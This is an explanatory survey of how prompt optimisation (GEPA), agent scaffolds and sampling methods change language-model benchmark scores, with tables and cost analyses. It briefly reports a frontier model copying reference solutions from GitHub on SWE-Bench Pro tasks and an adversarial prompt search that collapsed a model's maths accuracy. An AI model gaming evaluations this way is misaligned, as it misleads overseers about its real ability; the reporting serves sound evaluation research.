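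The sensitivity studies compare prompts that an ordinary user might write. If Q is the distribution of such prompts, sensitivity is the standard deviation of the score P(x) for x drawn from Q. Prompt optimisation asks how far a search can raise the score above that of a starting prompt x₀:

gain = max P(x) − P(x₀), with x ranging over the prompts tried.

The winning prompt usually has a different meaning from x₀, because it contains instructions that x₀ lacked.

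Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this search by having a language model rewrite prompts in light of their failures.

1. Start with a simple prompt, and divide the training questions into a feedback set and a selection set.
2. Find the prompts that have the best score so far on at least one selection question. Drop any that another prompt equals or beats everywhere, and pick one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more questions.
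3. Run the chosen prompt on a few feedback questions and collect the model's reasoning, the scores and any comments from the scorer, such as error messages.
4. Have a language model read this record and rewrite the prompt.
5. If the new prompt does better on the same few questions, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

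Step 2 keeps prompts that are good at different things. With Qwen3-8B on four tasks, this gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the current best prompt.

MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser, chooses instructions and worked examples together. The table compares the two on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
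| HoVer (checking claims) | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |

The starting prompts were very bare. For the second search in HotpotQA, the whole instruction was to produce a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's version adds that the first search has already covered part of the question and that the new query should target what is missing. A competent engineer would have included some of this, so the gain over a good handwritten prompt is probably smaller.

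Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Good formats often fail to transfer between models, so this result suggests that most of the gain came from information about the task rather than lucky wording.

With Qwen3-8B, GEPA's search took between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, each a full run of the system on one question. The search happens only once, but on HotpotQA it adds 23 rollouts per question if the prompt is used for only 300 questions. The model must also process the longer prompt on every question, so an optimised prompt uses more tokens than a bare one. GEPA's prompts were still up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include several worked examples.

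Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, looking for harmless-looking additions to the prompt that would lower the score of GPT-5 Mini, a reasoning model. A prompt with stray facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The model may well have solved many problems, but a program that reads the last line would find no answer there. A model that scores steadily across a dozen ordinary prompts can therefore still fail on one found by deliberate search.

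### Estimating what the best prompt could add

GEPA returns the best prompt it has found but doesn't estimate how much better another might be. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to estimate the remaining gain. It treats a prompt as a collection of fragments, which are short instructions such as "no filler words". The fragments come from a model's suggestions and from the edits that GEPA made. The search ranks the fragments by their individual effects, adds up to 48 of them in order and keeps the best-scoring combination. It then tries removing fragments and restoring others, and checks the result on separate questions.

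With Qwen3-8B and equal numbers of calls, this search scored 64.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 56.7% for GEPA, and 56.7% on HoVer, compared with 49.7%. It had smaller leads on AIME and PUPA and no significant lead on IFBench or LiveBench. Chance strongly affects such comparisons. Three GEPA runs on HotpotQA with the same budget scored 56.7%, 41.3% and 40.2%.

To estimate how many fragments the sampling has missed, Spangher and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to count species. Let S be the number of different fragments found, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The estimated total is

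S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).

With S = 40, f₁ = 12 and f₂ = 5, this gives 40 + 132/12 = 51, so about 11 fragments remain unseen. If many fragments have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. If further sampling mostly repeats known ones, f₁ falls and the estimate approaches S.

The formula counts fragments and does not measure their effect on the score. For that, the method plots the score of the prompt as fragments are added and fits a curve, for example

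V(k) = a − b · k^(−c),

where k is the number of fragments and a is the level that the curve approaches. The projected gain is the difference between the curve's value at the estimated total and its value at S.

Spangher and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to early scores and predicting later ones. The median error was about 2 points for predictions up to eight fragments ahead and 2.9 points for those further ahead. The fitted ceiling, a, was much less reliable. Later scores exceeded it 27% of the time overall and 56% of the time on HoVer, although the target was 5%.

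They then required the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score already seen, and fitted the curve to at least eight points. With these changes, scores up to eight fragments ahead exceeded the ceiling only 2.4% of the time. But on five of the six benchmarks the ceiling equals the best score seen, so the method predicts no further gain there. That prediction may be too low, because undiscovered fragments may resemble those found only once. On four of the five benchmarks with data for this comparison, fragments found once were worth more than those found at least three times (2.7 points against 0.4 on HotpotQA).

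The estimated number of fragments also depends on how they were sampled. For HotpotQA the estimate was 337, but leaving out one sampling run at a time gave values from 159 to 498, and using a stronger model to propose the fragments raised it to 1,061.

Spangher and colleagues say their estimate covers only prompts that their own sampling process has not yet drawn, not those another process might find. It also leaves out changes that cannot be split into fragments, such as a different tone or persona. A ceiling on performance over all possible prompts would mean little, since a prompt, like a scaffold, could contain the answers. A prompt can also encode a program for the model to carry out, which complicates proving what a model with capped compute cannot do.

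## Agent scaffolds around the same model

On a long task, a language model works as an agent, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action, often dozens of times. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the work of junior investment bankers, such as building financial models and slide decks. A single task took up to 539 model calls, and 97% of the steps used tools or code.

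The scaffold is the software that runs this loop. A model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so all it knows about its earlier work is the text that the scaffold sends it. A typical scaffold repeats five steps:

1. It builds the context from the instructions, the task, the tool descriptions and some record of earlier steps.
2. It sends this text to the model and looks for a tool call in the reply. If the reply breaks the required format, the scaffold can repair it, reject it or ask again.
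3. It runs the tool and turns the output, or the error message, into text for the next step.
4. If the record has grown too long, it drops or summarises old steps.
5. It stops if the model has submitted an answer or the budget has run out. Some scaffolds also check the answer first, and send the model back to work if the check fails.

### One bug under two scaffolds

Suppose a software library loses the time zone when it reads certain dates, and an agent has to fix the bug. A weak scaffold offers fifteen tools with long descriptions. The model prints whole files to find the right function. Its first edit command leaves out a required field, the scaffold returns a raw error, and the model tries the same command again. It runs the full test suite and gets thousands of lines of output. Later it reopens files it has already read, because the useful lines are now far back in a long record. Its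 fix restores the time zone but breaks another date format, and the scaffold does not detect this.

A strong scaffold's search tool returns only the matching lines, and its error messages identify the missing field. The scaffold also runs only the relevant tests, summarises old steps and checks the model's fix before submission. With this support, the model can find and fix a bug such as a broken date format.

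| Stage | Steps, weak scaffold | Steps, strong scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the function | 10 | 5 |
| Editing it | 8 | 4 |
| Running tests | 14 | 6 |
| Reopening files | 8 | 1 |
| Checking the fix | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

If the fixed part of the context has F tokens and each step adds s tokens to the record, a scaffold that resends the whole record makes the model read

F·T + s·T(T − 1)/2

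tokens over T steps. With F = 5,000 and s = 1,500, of which the model writes 500, the weak scaffold's 40 steps take 1.37 million tokens of reading and 20,000 of writing. A wasted step is expensive because every later call rereads its output. The 1,500 tokens from a useless step 10 are read 30 more times, which adds 45,000 tokens.

Suppose the strong scaffold has 2,000 fixed tokens and keeps the last eight steps in full, plus at most 6,000 tokens of summaries and extracts from older steps. Its 20 steps take about 290,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of the weak scaffold's total. Most of the reduction comes from taking fewer steps, since 20 steps with the weak scaffold's context would have taken 395,000 tokens.

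### A controlled comparison

This example is invented, but agents do fail in these ways. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models under three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept the full history, used verbose tool descriptions and never retried a failed tool. The improved one summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones, offered fewer tools and returned structured errors. The full one also ran checks at each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

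Under the minimal scaffold, the model often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of relevant information or broke something else. The table shows the average score over two runs and the total tokens for each combination.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5%, 29.7M | 56.5%, 16.5M | 65.5%, 24.5M |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0%, 18.9M | 58.5%, 9.7M | 63.5%, 10.0M |
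| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0%, 60.4M | 59.0%, 43.7M | 60.5%, 47.7M |

The full scaffold beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points and used fewer tokens with every model, so extra tokens cannot explain its lead. The reason for its lead over the improved scaffold is less clear, because it used more tokens than the improved scaffold did.

The comparison changes when costs are measured in dollars. The full scaffold cost more than the minimal one with GLM-5.1 ($21.39 against $12.54) and Kimi K2.6 ($33.83 against $24.29), and was cheaper only with GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that providers often charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request. A scaffold gets this discount if it only appends to its history, but can lose it if it rewrites earlier parts.

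Zhang and colleagues use the experiment to support a general claim, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M under scaffold H. They compare two variances:

- HV(M) is the variance of B(M, H) across scaffolds, with the model fixed.
- MV(H) is the variance of B(M, H) across models, with the scaffold fixed.

The thesis is that HV is often at least as large as MV on long tasks when the models have similar ability. In the experiment, HV averaged 18.48 squared percentage points and MV averaged 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

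The ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds the experiment includes. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and designed three scaffolds to differ from one another. This is a fair test of their thesis, which covers only comparable models, but including a weaker model would have raised MV. Leaving out the minimal scaffold, which few developers would choose, lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3.

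They also report that two models swapped rank in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt out of 200.

### Large gaps on other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which has tested some models under more than one scaffold. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software repositories, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower with HAL's scaffold, a gap too large to be chance even with 50 tasks, and Claude led GPT-5 by 22 points under either scaffold.

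*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which analyses HAL's data, lists 24 models and 26 combinations of model and scaffold for this benchmark, so only two models ran under both scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues quote gaps between the scaffolds for three models, perhaps from a different version of the leaderboard.

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 146 problems in spatial biology, the study of where in a tissue each gene is active. Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each problem three times with each scaffold.

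| Scaffold | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, adapted from a minimal coding agent | 38.4% | 31.3–45.4% |
| Claude Code | 48.1% | 40.9–55.3% |
| Latch | 61.7% | 55.3–68.1% |

The 23-point difference between the basic scaffold and Latch is larger than the 18-point difference between the best and worst of the seven models tested under the basic scaffold. But LatchBio built both the Latch scaffold and the benchmark. Latch's largest lead over Claude Code was on quality control, where it scored 55.8% against 30.0%. Those problems depend on field conventions, such as how many genes a cell must show to count as usable, so the scaffold may have supplied some of this knowledge.

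The scaffolds may also have used different amounts of compute. Workman and colleagues kept step and time limits the same within each scaffold's runs, but do not say whether the limits were the same across scaffolds. With the basic scaffold, Opus took only 2.8 steps per problem on average, at an average cost of $0.14, and there are no matching figures for the other two scaffolds. Under the basic scaffold, Opus solved 26% of the problems it finished in one step and 50% of those on which it took six or more. If Latch led the model to work longer, part of the 23-point difference comes from a larger budget.

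The same difficulty affects public leaderboards. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6, with scores from 58.0% to 79.8% and no costs given. Different companies submitted the entries, and some may have tuned their scaffolds to this benchmark.

### When the scaffold mainly changes the cost

Dan, Da and colleagues found much smaller differences between scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, then ran three open-weight models with three scaffolds on the remaining 642. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing. Each run had a 50-minute limit but no limit on tokens or steps.

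| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3, the differences between scaffolds could all be due to chance. For Kimi K3, only the gap between Pi and OpenCode is statistically significant. Inkling did clearly worse with Pi than with either of the other two scaffolds.

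Token use differed more than accuracy across scaffolds. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million under all three scaffolds.

Across all runs, the task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold's small share need not contradict the ratio of 7.8, because the two statistics measure different things. Dan and colleagues divide up the variance of single results, each a success or a failure, which vary a great deal even with one model and one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues use benchmark averages, which cancel out most of that variation.

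The three scaffolds averaged 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2% across the models, and the variance of those averages is about 0.00016. When 94% of runs succeed, the variance of a single result is 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.056. The three-point gap between scaffolds therefore corresponds to about 0.3% of the variance of a single result.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst scaffold, averaged over models | 10 points | 3 points |
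| Scaffold's share of the variance of single results | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| HV ÷ MV | 7.8 | 0.22 |

On the first two measures, the scaffold mattered two to three times as much in the earlier experiment. The much larger difference in the last row comes mostly from the models, because Inkling was far weaker than the other two, which raised MV. Without Inkling, the ratio for Dan and colleagues is 0.8, so results varied about as much between models as between scaffolds, and very little in either case.

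### Whether scaffolds agree on which model is best

If a scaffold raises every model's score by the same amount, it does not affect a ranking. Hardy and colleagues therefore measured how far two scaffolds would put the same models in the same order. For n tasks, their measure is

ρ = (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n) / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n + σ_MS² + σ_e²/n).

Here σ_M² is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, σ_MT² reflects how much models differ in which tasks suit them, σ_MS² reflects how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and σ_e² is the remaining noise. As the number of tasks grows, ρ approaches σ_M²/(σ_M² + σ_MS²). If σ_M² and σ_MS² are equal, adding tasks cannot raise ρ above 0.5.

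On nine HAL benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The estimates are uncertain because the data cover only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

The pooled data do not show whether scaffolds or models matter more overall. Hardy and colleagues estimated a probability of about 50% that performance varies more between models than between scaffolds. They found stronger evidence that a scaffold changes which tasks an agent solves, even if the total number solved stays the same. They estimated an 84% probability that results on individual tasks depended more on the scaffold than on the model.

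Using several scaffolds could raise coverage if a model solves different tasks under each. Dan and colleagues report that Inkling solved 23 tasks only under mini-swe-agent and 34 only under OpenCode. It solved 95.2% of the tasks under at least one of the two, compared with 91.6% under OpenCode alone. But Inkling would also solve somewhat different tasks in two runs under the same scaffold, and the study counted only one run per combination, so it cannot show whether changing the scaffold adds more than trying again.

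### Reasons the results differ

Some large gaps arise because a scaffold is broken or does not suit the model. In the SpatialBench tests, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 made about seven formatting errors per run, while GPT-5.2 made none. All 119 Grok runs that reached the 100-step limit failed. Workman and colleagues attribute the errors to the models rather than to unclear instructions, but they did not test Grok under a second scaffold, which might have accepted another format. Faults can also occur outside the main loop. Pi and OpenCode made agents use a version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's. This crashed the grader in 13 runs, which counted as failures.

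A simple scaffold can still work well. With only a command line, mini-swe-agent did about as well as Pi and OpenCode with two of the three models. The minimal scaffold in the earlier experiment had weaknesses such as no retries, raw error messages and a 50-step limit. That limit, which Dan and colleagues did not impose, matters most for an agent that wastes steps.

A model may also do better under the conventions it learned in training, so a scaffold can be a good or bad match for it before the task begins, as Gorinova and colleagues point out. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified under SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% under the scaffold of its developer, xAI. On an earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. But a developer's scaffold is not always the best one for its model. Claude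 Code had the lowest score of the nine Terminal-Bench entries for Opus 4.6, almost 22 points below the best.

Differences in what agents can access can also inflate the gap between scaffolds. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The team therefore blocked the network and turned off web tools. Earlier comparisons may have favored scaffolds with web access, although nobody has measured how much this contributed to the gap for Opus 4.5.

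Scaffolds can help more on long tasks, because the record grows and errors can accumulate. But in SpatialBench, the basic scaffold scored far below the others even though its runs averaged fewer than three steps. The model's existing score also limits the gain, since a scaffold can add at most three points when the model already solves 97% of a benchmark. Yet GLM-5.3 hardly depended on the scaffold even on 51 especially hard tasks that Dan and colleagues selected from their set, where it had more room to improve. It solved 43 or 44 of them under every scaffold, while Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 and Inkling between 21 and 32.

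Some scaffolds also do part of the task themselves. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to download pages of trade records, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the clean data. The original scaffold did all of this automatically. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The grader also gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

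When the models had to make these decisions themselves and the grader compared their records with the correct ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. With the original scaffold, all the models tested had submitted identical data. The scaffold hid large differences in ability, but it also produced results that some of these models could not have produced alone.

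The same study found smaller but substantial effects on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations. Switching among the benchmark's own four scaffolds shifted one model's average reward by up to 0.267 and changed how the models ranked.

### How a cost difference becomes an accuracy difference

None of the three main experiments gave every scaffold the same token budget. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limited steps, Dan and colleagues limited time, and Workman and colleagues limited both. A scaffold that uses more tokens can therefore score as well as one that uses fewer in these tests, but it would fall behind under a tight token cap.

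Let F(B) be the share of tasks that a model solves within B tokens under the more efficient scaffold. If a second scaffold needs c times as many tokens for every task, it solves F(B/c) within the same cap. The difference in accuracy is

F(B) − F(B/c).

The performance difference between two scaffolds running the same model at a fixed compute budget B is close to zero when B is large enough for nearly all tasks under both scaffolds, or too small for almost any task. Between these extremes, the difference can be large.

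Kimi K3's averages of 1.3 and 2.6 million tokens give c = 2. Dan and colleagues do not report how many tasks it solved within a given number of tokens, so the following table assumes that both scaffolds eventually solve every task and that the tokens needed follow a lognormal distribution, in which most tasks need fairly few tokens and a few need very many. The medians are 0.8 and 1.6 million tokens, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, which reproduces the two averages.

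| Cap per task | Efficient scaffold | Scaffold needing twice the tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8M | 50% | 24% | 26 points |
| 1.6M | 76% | 50% | 26 points |
| 3.2M | 92% | 76% | 16 points |
| 6.4M | 98% | 92% | 6 points |
| 25.6M | 100% | 100% | less than 1 point |

The two scaffolds would do equally well in a test with a generous budget, but at a cap of 1.6 million tokens, one solves three quarters of the tasks and the other solves half. Changing the budget can also reverse which scaffold does better. Without a token limit, Kimi K3 scored 1.5 points lower under Pi than under mini-swe-agent, though the difference may be due to chance. Under a tight cap, Pi would probably do better than mini-swe-agent.

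The calculation assumes that a run uses the same number of tokens with or without a cap. A scaffold that shows the model its remaining budget might lead it to use fewer tokens, and one that submits the current version of the fix when the tokens run out would turn some unfinished runs into successful ones. In the main tests of SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the time limit, and in 65 of them the fix was already correct.

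A better stopping rule could also save tokens. For each model and scaffold, the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Ending unusually long runs early would therefore save tokens mostly on runs that were going to fail, though it would also end some that would have succeeded if allowed to continue.

A more efficient scaffold can also use the tokens it saves to make more attempts. A token cap that covers one attempt with the less efficient scaffold can cover two with the efficient one, but the efficient scaffold then needs a way to pick the right attempt.

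A token cap is also less strict for a scaffold that needs fewer tokens. Suppose a regulator wants a model to solve no more than half the tasks, tests it with the less efficient scaffold in the table, and sets the cap at 1.6 million tokens. A user who switches to the more efficient scaffold will solve 76% of the tasks within that cap. The regulator would have to halve the cap to bring this back to 50%.

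## How far later methods have raised unchanged models

A better way to run an old model raises its best known score without changing its weights. Some of these increases have been very large, but many came with a larger inference budget or with fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten on a vocabulary quiz. To put such improvements on one scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, ask how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. They call this factor the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

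1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the new method.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the method.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If ten times as much training compute adds 20 points on a benchmark, a prompt that raises a model from 50% to 64% has a gain of 10^(14/20), or about 5. If it adds only 5 points, the same prompt has a gain of 10^(14/5), or about 630. A very high gain can therefore mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. One such calculation gave a gain of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning combined with majority voting on MATH, and Davidson and colleagues warn that some of these estimates are implausibly high.

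They ran no experiments. In most cases, they looked for a published result in which a small model with the method beat a larger one without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the method's gain. For example, a chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on school mathematics more than enlarging it to 540 billion parameters did. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute, so the gain is at least ninefold.

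### What the gains cost

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and several were above 20. The table gives each method's inference cost as a multiple of the cost without it.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost | What needed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | 5–50× | nothing |
| Chain of thought | over 9 | 10× | nothing |
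| LATS, an agent that searches over actions | over 10 | about 80× | nothing |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 | 200× | a verifier |
| Verifier trained on individual steps | about 8 | 1× | a verifier |
| AlphaCode's training and selection methods | about 6 | under 2× | the model and a test writer |
| Retrieval of similar text | over 43 on one dataset | under 1.1× | the model |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | over 20 | 1× | the model |
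| WebGPT (web browser) | over 13 | 1× | the model |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 1× | the model |
| Learning from a larger model's answers | about 10 | 1× | the model |
| Learning from its own checked programs | over 22 | 1× | the model |
| InstructGPT (learning from human feedback) | over 3,900 at following instructions | 1× | the model |

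Every method that needed no training made inference use at least five times as much compute. The other methods needed training, typically with under 1% of the original training compute, so most of these gains required changing the model. Some of the extra compute for worked examples may be avoidable, since the software can process the examples once and reuse the result for every question.

The verifier trained on individual steps comes closest to showing a gain from using the same inference compute better. It selected answers about 8 points more accurately than a verifier trained only on final answers, with no extra inference compute. A model with 200 times as much training compute had gained 20 points. At that rate, an 8-point gain is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute. But training this verifier took 800,000 human judgements of individual steps.

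The figure for chain of thought is probably too high for other models. The largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, so enlarging the model helped less than it would have with enough text. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the estimate was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

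The compute-equivalent gain also does not account for the extra compute a larger model uses at inference. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM uses about nine times as much compute per token as the 62-billion-parameter version. If a chain of thought makes the smaller model's answers ten times as long, it uses about as much compute per answer as the larger model does without one. With the verifier and 100 answers, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter one but used about eight times as much inference compute.

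Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated general rates at which inference compute can replace training compute. On most language tasks, they expected that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute would take 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Where a program can easily check answers, as in coding and formal proofs, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute could offset a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut in training compute. These rates describe what a model gains from a larger inference budget.

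### GPT-4 and GPT-4o on software issues

SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, can be used to compare one model's scores under different scaffolds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold based on document retrieval and 28.3% with the later scaffold CodeR, an increase from 8 tasks to 85. OpenAI does not give the compute used or the exact versions of GPT-4. CodeR probably used many more tokens, so an unknown part of the tenfold increase comes from a larger budget.

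GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench can double when only the test set changes. In OpenAI's results, the May 2024 version of the model, using a scaffold called Agentless, solved 16% of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The Verified tasks were chosen after software developers had screened out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. A rise from 23.2% to 38.8% under successive scaffolds is sometimes quoted for GPT-4o, but OpenAI's results confirm neither figure. The rise is evidence about scaffolds only if both scores come from the same version of the model and the same test set.

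The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists another GPT-4o score, 29.8%, at a total cost of $79.84, or about 16 cents per task. That run used the August 2024 version of the model, so the scaffold may not be the only reason its score differs from 33.2%.

Agentless takes the model through three fixed stages (finding the faulty code, writing repairs and checking them) instead of letting it choose its own actions. The first version of *Agentless* (2024) solved 27.33% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.34 per issue, and a later version solved 32.00% at $0.70. Even if both versions ran the same GPT-4o, the later one cost about twice as much per issue, so the 4.7-point gain did not come at a fixed budget.

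Dated leaderboard results are even harder to interpret. SWE-bench's news page lists 12.47% for SWE-agent in March 2024 and 65% for mini-SWE-agent in July 2025, but the first score is on the original tasks and the second is on the Verified ones, and newer models had appeared in between. The Verified leaderboard also mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review them. These scores are now of historical interest, since Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 97.00% for Claude Opus 5, a newer model, as of September 2026.

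### Power sampling

A later method can also raise a model's score by changing how tokens are sampled. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested whether this could match reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. If such training mainly favors answers that were already likely under the original model, a suitable sampling method might have the same effect without changing the weights.

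Their method, power sampling, draws whole answers y with probability proportional to

p(y | x)^α,

where p is the model's own distribution and α is greater than 1. This makes probable answers more probable and improbable ones rarer. It differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately, without considering how the text could continue.

Suppose that an answer can begin with step a, which has probability 0.4 and only one continuation, or with step b, which has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. The answer through a has probability 0.4, and each answer through b has probability 0.2. With α = 4, the total weights are

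- through a: 0.4⁴ = 0.0256
- through b: 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048

Power sampling therefore chooses *a* 84% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1/4 chooses *a* only 16% of the time, because the weights at the first step are 0.4⁴ for *a* and 0.6⁴ for the alternative.

Calculating the exact probabilities would require adding up the weights of all possible answers. Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two texts' weights.

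1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. Let x be the old text, x′ the new one, and q the probability of producing one from the other by rewriting. The software keeps x′ with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}, and otherwise keeps x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 happen ten times before the model writes the next block. Later rewrites can reach back into earlier blocks.

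The reinforcement-learned models in the table had trained on other MATH problems.

| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
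| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on MATH for the two Qwen models, and beat it on HumanEval for both Qwen models and Phi. The HumanEval comparison for Phi is weak because reinforcement learning made that model worse at programming.

Most of the improvement over plain sampling came from lowering the temperature, which needs no extra samples. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, this accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points. Power sampling added another 3.0 to 7.8 points on MATH and 6.1 to 14.7 on HumanEval, but these gains needed a much larger budget. With N rewrites per block, blocks of B tokens and answers of T tokens, Karan and Du estimate that it generates

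N · T / (4B)

times as many tokens as a single answer. With their settings and an average answer of 679 tokens, this is 8.84. The formula leaves out the first drafts and rounds down the number of blocks. Adding up the four blocks of a 679-token answer directly gives about 14 times as many tokens.

The multiplier also grows with the length of the answer, so the same settings would require about 130 times as much compute for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens. The main results do not include a majority vote with the same number of tokens. On MATH, where voting is easy, such a vote could have used at least eight samples per problem. The reinforcement-learned model had different weights and gave its answer in one pass, so an equal inference budget would also have allowed a majority vote over several of its answers.

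### Later tests of power sampling

Power sampling helped much less in a test with a newer model and harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, again with α = 4 and ten rewrites per block. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.75%, greedy decoding 13.33% and ordinary sampling 9.58%. On 90 older AIME problems, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.00%, below greedy decoding's 11.11%. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition. Power sampling also used many times as many tokens as greedy decoding.

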